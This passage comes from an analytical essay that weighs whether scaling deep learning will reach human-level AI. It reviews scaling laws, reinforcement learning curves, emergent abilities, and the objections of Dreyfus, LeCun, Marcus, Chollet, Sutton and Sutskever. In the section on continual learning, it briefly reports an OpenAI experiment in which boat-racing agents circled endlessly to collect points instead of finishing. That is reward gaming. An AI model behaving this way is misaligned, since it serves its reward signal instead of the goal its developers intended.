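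The second argument for the hypothesis is that one method has worked in many different areas. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found in 2017 that error fell as a power law in the amount of data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In 2020 Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI found laws of the same form for images, video and mathematical problems. Researchers had previously built separate systems for each of these areas, often using decades of specialist knowledge. Gwern calls the tendency of larger networks to become more capable and more general "the blessings of scale", and wrote in a later follow-up that "the curves have not bent".

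### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since 2024, much of the progress has come from methods these laws don't cover. In that year OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. It solved 83% when it gave its most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Accuracy rose steadily with more compute, both during reinforcement learning and at answer time.

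Developers thus had two more ways to turn compute into performance, but the curves for reinforcement learning have a different shape. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues measured them in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that as compute increases, the share of problems a model solves follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. They could predict the later part of a long run from its early part, so reinforcement learning also scales predictably. But the ceiling depended on the training recipe, and once a run is near its ceiling, more compute with the same recipe improves performance little.

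Meanwhile, pre-training seemed to stall. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of its own computer code. The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between had come from later stages of training. In early 2026 the loss began to fall seven times as fast, at about 0.156 a year, up from about 0.022, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

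Extrapolating the new slope is risky. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once, which would produce a burst rather than a lasting rate. OpenAI credits long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from automation, which is compatible with gw's argument. The sample of code is also small. The chart plots loss against release dates, so it cannot test a law about compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data but would like to see the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis.

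According to Raschka, pre-training gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. If so, the two kinds of training complement each other, and gains in one can make up for a pause in the other. This supports the optimists' case but changes their claim. The trend in capability from 2020 to 2026 joins several curves rather than continuing a single one, and developers had to find each new curve before progress on the previous one ran out.

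### Why Amodei and Anthropic extrapolate

Amodei, who worked on the first scaling laws at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, is the most prominent advocate of extrapolation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines his goal, "powerful AI", as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields that can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. Semafor reported in January 2026 that, based on current improvement, he expected AI to soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws have more than a decade of evidence behind them, and that powerful AI is likely if they hold for only another year or two.

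Amodei describes these scaling laws as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with more computing power. The published laws predict only a slow decline in loss. His forecast depends on the additional claim that this decline brings general capability.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) starts from several measures that had all risen quickly, including the length of software tasks models can complete and their success at reproducing published research. It says that every capability Anthropic can measure, including vaguer ones such as code quality, has followed the same curve, and that "we have not yet seen that curve bend." According to the article, people still lead in research taste, the judgment of which problems matter and which results to trust. But it suggests that taste may be one more thing that AI systems fail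 at for a time and then learn, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny, tracking what other people believe and solving linguistic riddles.

Anthropic also argues that the judgment AI systems lack may matter less than it seems. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI systems already do well. An optimist who accepts this only needs to show that the process of improving the present method will find whatever it still lacks for human-level ability.

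Deep learning has an impressive record of overcoming obstacles. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post from the GPT-3 period, the blogger nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning. As a forecast about AI, this was wrong, and OpenAI's models have since resolved open problems in mathematics. But nostalgebraist was writing about larger models of the same kind, and the prediction did much better as a forecast about scale alone. The biggest early advance in reasoning came with reinforcement learning, when loss had hardly changed.

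A list of fallen obstacles is also biased, because it includes only obstacles that somebody could turn into a test and leaves out those that remain. If ten have fallen and three remain, the three must be of the same kind as the ten for the ten to be evidence that the next will fall.

Supporters of this view still think they have much more evidence than a rising trend. They have a reason to expect better prediction to bring new abilities, the same pattern in unrelated kinds of data, and forecasts that came true. For example, before OpenAI trained GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. A dead-end method would be unlikely to pass all of these tests. This is a serious reply to Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus, because the research they criticized had early successes but very little theory about why more should follow. But deep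 learning's successes may share a cause, since they come from fields with huge amounts of digital data or with answers that software can check.

Anthropic acknowledges that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce research judgment. It also says that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, though it thinks this is unlikely.

Amodei's confidence in the trend has led him to call for slowing it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors and that safety work was falling behind. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* quotes him as saying, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that in November he published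 a second essay and disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. If companies do slow down, progress may level off for reasons unrelated to the limits of deep learning, and a plateau would then be weaker evidence against the optimists.

### From lower loss to greater ability

The case depends on the link between loss and ability, and the best evidence for that link comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matched losses to abilities. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's sample of code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use a written chain of reasoning productively. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results on open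 problems in mathematics once it moved to a model at about 0.76.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be. He also stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This makes the match between abilities and losses much weaker evidence than Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws, which later models could contradict. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, and some match was certain because there were only a handful of models and their loss and ability both improved over time.

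The lowest loss a model can reach is unknown, which makes the link between loss and intelligence even harder to test. Pachocki argues that as models approach this floor, loss will appear to improve more slowly while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, and the arithmetic of rare tokens suggests how. But if a fast decline in loss counts as progress and a slow one counts as even deeper progress, no result would count against the view.

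Loss also misses everything that happens after pre-training. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a capability index that combines many benchmarks, in a version Anthropic uses internally. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

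| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. Kaplan found the same among Anthropic's models, where the scores of three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. A lower loss probably does make reinforcement learning more effective, as Pachocki and Raschka both believe. But predicting what a model can do also requires knowing how its developer trained it after pretraining.

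### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Even without reinforcement learning, a model's loss can improve smoothly while its performance on a task improves abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 could almost never add three-digit numbers correctly until they reached 13 billion weights, when their accuracy jumped. The paper lists dozens of such cases. If the paper is right, scores of zero on a task are very little help in predicting whether the next model will succeed.

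Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only when the whole answer is right. The chance of credit is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score goes from 0.1% to 11%. At 0.9 it is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. A model that improves steadily can therefore score near zero for a long time before its score rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose gradually instead of jumping. On a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

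The scoring rule explains many jumps, but the jumps still matter. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is useless, and for the person who needs it, the jump from 11% to 90% is what matters. The scoring rule may also not explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of three sizes at many points in their training. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a task whatever their size, which supports the link between loss and ability. On some tasks, however, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and smoother scoring did not remove the threshold.

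If emergence is an artefact of scoring, the underlying progress is smooth and extrapolation has a sound basis. If emergence is real, models may acquire abilities that could not be foreseen from any chart, but then no chart can show that human-level ability will be among them. Pachocki's article relies on both ideas, since he expects smooth progress to continue and also to bring surprises.

### Forecasting task scores from smaller models

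Researchers have tried to predict task scores directly. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. In 2024, Meta forecast a large Llama 3 model's score on a science exam in two steps. It first used small models to predict how much probability the large model would give to the correct answers, then used the known relation between that probability and accuracy to predict the score. The forecast covered a ten-thousandfold range of compute and was only slightly too low.

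The small models already showed some sign of ability on these tasks. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) partly overcame this limitation. They gave small models extra training on a task at which they were still guessing, which made the jump in performance appear at a smaller model size. This sometimes let them predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would succeed without the extra training. Developers want to predict several generations ahead, which would require forecasting across a much larger increase in compute.

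Success is also less consistent than the best-known examples suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data and found that task performance followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. On other tasks, performance jumped, levelled off or got worse as loss fell, and apparently minor changes to an experiment could change the pattern.

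Forecasts of this kind need a task that can be scored and results from smaller models that have attempted it. Both exist for a named exam. Human-level general ability includes unfamiliar work that nobody has yet turned into a test, so a developer cannot fit a curve to it as OpenAI did for programming problems. To forecast general ability from the existing curves, optimists must assume that ability on measured tasks will carry over to unmeasured ones.

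## The view that current methods lack something essential

An old objection to neural networks is that they will not generalize the way people do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus raised it in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), when researchers were returning to neural networks after more than a decade of neglect. Later critics, some of whom helped build deep learning, name narrower gaps. They disagree about what is missing, so a result that refutes one critic may not refute the others.

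### A network without needs or a body

The Dreyfus brothers asked what makes a new case "the same type" as the ones a network has learned from, because the examples alone do not determine the answer. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles, but with 7 if the gap between numbers grows by one each time. People mostly agree on such puzzles because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network that continues the sequence differently has followed another rule that fits the examples equally well.

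A designer can restrict a network to rules of an approved kind, but the brothers argued that the network would then depend on the designer's good sense and lack it in any setting the designer did not foresee. The alternative is a network that shares the human sense of what is appropriate. They thought such a network might need the size and structure of a brain, and that it must have "our needs, desires, and emotions" and a humanlike body that can be hurt.

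A network can seem to have learned a task when it has only learned an incidental feature of its examples. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, illustrated this with a story about an army network that learned to find tanks hidden in a forest. It did well, but someone then noticed that all the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy day. The network had learned to recognize shadows. Dreyfus gives no source, and Gwern Branwen, who traced many versions, concluded that the story is probably a legend. But real networks do have this problem. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks for spotting pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals, and that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from.

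Language models are evidence against the claim about bodies. They have no bodies, yet they usually interpret ambiguous requests as a person would. They learned to do this from text written by people, who do have bodies and needs. The brothers may therefore have been right that a network must share our sense of relevance, but wrong about how it could acquire one. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, made a similar point about values to the publication Transformer, saying that models that learn to predict human writing also seem to pick up roughly normal human values. A defender of the brothers could still reply that a sense of relevance learned from text will fail in situations nobody has written about.

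Later progress has also weakened their doubts about what computers could do. In 1988 the brothers likened researchers' confidence that networks would master stepwise problem solving to the misplaced confidence of the 1960s. Reasoning models have since mastered much of this kind of problem solving. In 1992 Dreyfus wrote that the brain's "hundreds of thousands of billions" of synapses could store statistics on a scale beyond any foreseeable computer. But a hundred thousand billion numbers, at two bytes each, take up 200 terabytes, which fits on about ten large hard disks.

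Dreyfus also doubted that computers could learn which facts matter in a situation, because the procedures he knew would need statistics on every combination of features. Fifty yes-or-no features have about 10¹⁵ combinations. A deep network doesn't store these statistics, because training adjusts its weights to respond to the useful combinations. Dreyfus had repeated the mistake Papert accused him of in 1968, which was to treat the failure of one procedure as the failure of all.

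His remarks on training have held up better. He objected that the person who picks the examples supplies the intelligence, and that a trained network cannot detect when the world has changed and its training no longer applies. He called reinforcement learning "a small step in the right direction" because it needs no teacher, but noted that a programmer still has to write the rule that defines the reward. Unlike games, most of life does not come with such a rule, and developers still face this problem.

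### A model of the physical world

LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, believes that deep learning can reach human-level ability but that language models cannot. He thinks they lack a world model, the ability to predict how an action will change the world and to plan with those predictions. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he also faults them for having no lasting memory of their experiences. He grants that language models are very good at writing code and will become more useful. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he was still calling them a dead end in July 2026.

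He thinks scale will not help partly because text carries too little information. In his talks he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that her optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a learner gains, since one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. People blind from birth also reach normal intelligence, though they still learn by moving and touching.

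LeCun has also argued that errors in a language model's answer compound. Suppose each token has a probability e of putting the answer on a wrong path, and that the model can never get back. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

(1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, the formula gives 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for one of 10,000. But it assumes that models can't notice and correct their mistakes. Reasoning models can, and they do better when they write more.

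LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and learns to predict the next representation instead of the next word or pixel. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, but a JEPA can ignore the leaves because it does not have to draw them. At a computer vision conference in September 2026, LeCun dismissed pixel prediction as the wrong problem, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. The company World Labs makes a related criticism of video-generating world models, including its own. The publication Transformer quotes the company as saying their output is limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is".

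A JEPA can make its predictions perfect without learning anything, by giving every observation the same representation. LeWorldModel, which LeCun and colleagues published in March 2026, prevents this by making the representations follow a bell-shaped distribution, so they cannot all be the same. To plan, it represents the present scene and the goal, predicts where various sequences of actions would lead, chooses the sequence that ends nearest the goal, and revises the plan as it acts.

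Agenda Digitale's *World model su GPU* reports that LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one chip. It makes a plan in 0.98 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier model, and succeeded in 86% to 96% of attempts at tasks such as pushing a block into place. But it plans only about five steps ahead, and the researchers have tested it only in simulation, as 鉅亨網's *楊立昆對了？* notes. Meta's larger V-JEPA 2 (2025) has controlled real robots. After training on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in new places about 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressively little robot experience, though the tasks were very simple.

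The approach also has some theoretical support. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that one kind of JEPA recovers the true variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed. The proof assumes that these variables follow a bell-shaped distribution and that the training data cover the possible states evenly. In tests with a simulated robot arm, the model's representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the arm's poses were evenly spread, but never more than 50% when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. This is awkward for LeCun, because animals and robots gather most of their experience while pursuing goals.

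In an October 2026 preprint, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, LeCun compares his approach directly with language models. The paper starts from the conjecture that as networks grow, those trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, come to represent the world in the same way. A text JEPA with 109 million weights matched the representations of image models better than any language model in the comparison, the largest of which had 72 billion weights. It also needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to match them equally well.

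Matching representations do not amount to general ability, but the paper does weaken LeCun's strongest claim, that language models are a dead end. It treats next-token prediction as an inferior kind of JEPA that approaches the same representation only through scale, and calls it "remarkably inefficient". This is a much milder criticism, and developers with enough money can tolerate inefficiency. The result also bears on a question Dreyfus asked in 1992, whether networks that start from different random weights discover the same underlying features. He reported that nobody had found such agreement, but researchers now find a good deal of it.

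Other evidence on what language models learn about the world is mixed. The Othello network described earlier had learned the board, but Transformer mentions a network that gave nearly flawless driving directions in New York while its internal map was full of impossible routes. In 2023 Google DeepMind adapted a model trained on web text and images to control a robot. The result, RT-2, succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, so knowledge from the web helps a robot act. LeCun would be wrong if a later model of this kind could plan long, unfamiliar physical tasks without a separately designed world model.

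LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, has yet to show that its approach does better. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before it had a product or a research result in its own name. In December 2025, LeCun and some of AMI's future staff had published VL-JEPA, which understood images about as well as the best models of similar size with almost three times fewer decoding operations. This improved efficiency but did not add a new ability. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that AMI's co-founder Michael Rabbat said in September 2026 that the company was still at the research stage and planned no product announcements.

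World models will probably need scale as well. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Better models need vast amounts of first-person video, which is much scarcer than text, and startups are paying people to film their housework with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

### Rules that hold for every case

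The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks lack the ability to apply a rule to every case, including cases unlike those in training. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes a simple network trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which always end in 0. Given 1111, the network produces 1110, while a person who has seen 1010 copied as 1010 will produce 1111. Each output digit has its own weights, and the weights for the last digit have only been trained to produce 0, so training on more even numbers would not help. Marcus concluded that the mind must use symbols that can stand for anything, as x does in algebra.

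A different network design solved this problem. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so it can use what it learns about copying in one place everywhere else. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found parts of language models that copy patterns from earlier in the text, even in random sequences. Marcus's broader complaint is about reliability. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers as dependably as short ones, while a language model without tools tends to make more mistakes as the numbers grow.

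Marcus proposes combining networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, is trying a version of it at his startup Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March 2026. He compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data but always has holes. He argues that because the model's weights are fixed after training, it can recombine the concepts it has but cannot form new ones.

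The company's first example is weak evidence for this. An engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the company says the system produced a successful design based on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's reporter and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists have published work on such structures for decades, so the idea was probably in Claude's training data.

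Marcus's position has become hard to test because leading systems now routinely write and run a program when they need an exact answer. He counts such systems as neurosymbolic, and so as support for his view. His opponents can answer that a network learned to write the program without anyone designing its concepts by hand. A network that applied new rules without any tools, as reliably in unfamiliar cases as in familiar ones, would show that Marcus was wrong about networks. If tools are allowed, he and the companies he criticizes no longer disagree much.

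### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that AI researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weighting terms, his formula comes to

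intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts a task, and experience is the information it takes in while learning the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the situations it must handle differ from those it has practised on. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 10, and both start with priors of 5. If one needs experience of 5 and the other needs 995, dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives scores of 1 and 0.01. Chollet defines priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so in practice his definition guides the design of tests but does not yield a score.

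More training data raises a model's skill, but it also raises the bottom of the fraction. A larger model may therefore do better on every benchmark without becoming more intelligent in Chollet's sense. He favors systems that solve a new problem by assembling a small program for it, with a neural network suggesting which pieces are worth trying. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build them. It would count against his view of deep learning if scaling alone produced a system that learned new tasks from as little experience as a person needs, provided its developers could not have prepared for those tasks.

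Whether language models already do this depends on whether the formula treats their pre-training as experience or as priors. A model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, but it has needed an enormous amount of experience if pre-training counts. It looks much more efficient if pre-training is treated as a rough equivalent of evolution, which gave people their priors. Marblestone suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in a human world, not at learning in general. Chollet could accept this, since he measures intelligence only over a stated range of tasks.

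If the goal is to do nearly all paid work, Chollet's gap matters mainly for jobs that have little data or that change faster than developers can retrain the model.

### Learning that does not stop

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that a language model learns to predict what a person would write next, not what will happen. An agent that expects a door to open and finds it locked learns something about the door, whereas a model trained on text learns only what people wrote about doors. He also thinks that intelligence requires a goal, and that predicting the next token does not qualify as one because it changes nothing in the world.

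Sutton argues that more pre-training cannot fix this because the world is too big to learn in advance. No training set contains the habits of next year's colleagues or the quirks of a program not yet written. An agent has to learn such things on the job, but a language model's weights stay fixed once it is in use. The model can keep notes or reread the conversation, but neither changes the weights. Sutton thinks a squirrel comes closer to what is needed, and that understanding how a squirrel learns would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

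Deep networks are not good at learning continually either. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. It scored about 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, no better than a network with a single layer. The network had gradually lost its ability to learn. The team largely prevented the loss by continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random weights. So ordinary training does have the fault Sutton describes, but a modest change to the method largely repaired it in these experiments.

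Sutton wants agents that learn everything from their own actions, throughout their lives. His former student David Silver, who led the reinforcement learning programme at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a company with the same aim. According to the publication Transformer, the company has no product and is unlikely to have one soon. Silver's best evidence is still AlphaZero (2017), which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without examples of human play and beat the best specialized programs. But those games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play enormous numbers of practice games. Dreyfus's question about who writes the reward rule also applies to this approach. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents rewarded for points in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect them instead of finishing the race.

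Language model training has also moved some way towards what Sutton advocates, since reinforcement learning trains models on the results of their own attempts. He would be wrong that language models are a dead end if one could start from what people have written and then keep learning from its work for months without losing earlier skills. World-model researchers also want models that keep learning. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model, built with LeCun and others, that adjusts while it plans, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

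### High scores and poor generalization

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and did as much as anyone to show that scale works. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the field with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first, only more so. Developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why a model can do very well on a test and then, when asked to fix a bug, reintroduce one it had just removed.

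He expected that a hundred times more scale would still make a difference but would not transform what models can do, because pre-training data is finite and the weakness is in how models learn from it. Researchers would therefore have to look for new ideas again, this time with much bigger computers.

Sutskever would not say what he is building at his company, Safe Superintelligence, but one idea he discussed is that people learn well partly because their emotions let them judge how they are doing long before they see a final result. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks. His idea is close to the Dreyfus brothers' claim about needs and emotions, but Sutskever treats emotion as something engineers might reproduce without a body.

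His claim is easier to test than most because it is about amounts of experience. If heavy training in one field made a model much better at distant ones, or if new models needed steadily fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar job, current methods would be closing the gap he describes.

### How soon a missing idea could arrive

Optimists reply to all these critics that earlier gaps have closed. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Larger language models learned about tables, but Marcus's copying problem needed a new network design, and the big advance in mathematical reasoning needed reinforcement learning. The record therefore supports confidence in deep learning as a whole more than confidence in making the same model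 bigger.

Some heads of AI companies accept that new ideas may be needed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes a 2026 talk in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet that there is "another new architecture to find". Altman expected it to bring as big a gain as the transformer did over LSTMs, an earlier design that read text one word at a time. The quoted words do not amount to the concession in the headline, because Altman could believe that a better design exists and still think the present one would be enough.

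Even if human-level ability requires a new paradigm, it might not be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Large language models and the transformer are nine years old, so he expects an equally big advance in about nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three. He expects an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, in 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within five.

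His numbers follow from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two paradigms. If the last one is a years old, the chance of waiting more than w years for the next is

P(wait > w) = a / (a + w)

The table extends this calculation to other advances on his list and to longer waits.

| Size of the missing advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
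|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chains of reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Language models and the transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on how big the missing piece is, and the critics and their opponents disagree about that. Alexander calls his estimate "a useful upper bound", but for an advance on the scale of the transformer, the same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years.

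The rule also uses no information about AI except the date of the last breakthrough. Alexander's list has nothing between multilayer networks in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 1970 the rule would have given even odds of a breakthrough by 1973, and in 2009, a year before one came, even odds by 2051. In any gap, the even-odds date is too early during the first half and too late during the second. The rule is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but it can't support much confidence in a particular decade.

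Alexander thinks the next advance will come sooner than the rule implies, because the number of researchers has grown so fast and AI may soon help them. Chollet would point out that most of those researchers work on language models. In 2024 he complained that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). His reasons were that leading companies had stopped publishing their research and that language models had drawn attention away from everything else.

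Alexander also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly, because the computing power already exists. He thinks most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. His argument may hold for a new network design that learns from the same text. It is less convincing for LeCun's world models, which need video that people have yet to record, or for Sutton's agents, which have to gather their own experience. The next big advance also might not supply what these critics think is missing, since in their view even the transformer, a huge step, did not.

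But Alexander's main point does not depend on his numbers. Even if language models cannot reach human-level ability, it does not follow that such ability is far away, and some of the critics agree. In the interview where he described how badly models generalize, Sutskever also said he expected a system that learns as well as a person within five to 20 years.

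## The view that the goal cannot be reached by learning from data

Most critics who think that deep learning lacks something expect a better method to supply it, but a smaller group thinks that no method could. The most carefully worked-out case for this view is a mathematical proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the mind is a kind of computer, so at least one program that behaves like a person must exist. But they argue that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

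### What makes a problem intractable

Computer scientists call a method tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Comparing every pair in a list of n names takes about n²/2 steps, or 4,950 for 100 names. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, so that method is not tractable. At a billion settings a second, 30 switches take about one second, 60 take 37 years, and 100 take 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more switches in the same time.

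Many problems, such as a very large sudoku, are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. The class of problems whose answers are easy to check is called NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a tractable method for solving it would yield one for all of them. Such a method would break the best modern encryption (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Almost all computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. The proof by van Rooij's team assumes that they are right, which is a very minor weakness.

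Mathematicians use a reduction to show that a new problem is hard. They show that anyone with a fast method for the new problem could use it to solve an old problem already known to be hard. If the old problem has no fast method, neither does the new one.

### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things people might do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

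chance that A's behaviour is human-like ≥ (share of all behaviours that are human-like) + ε(n)

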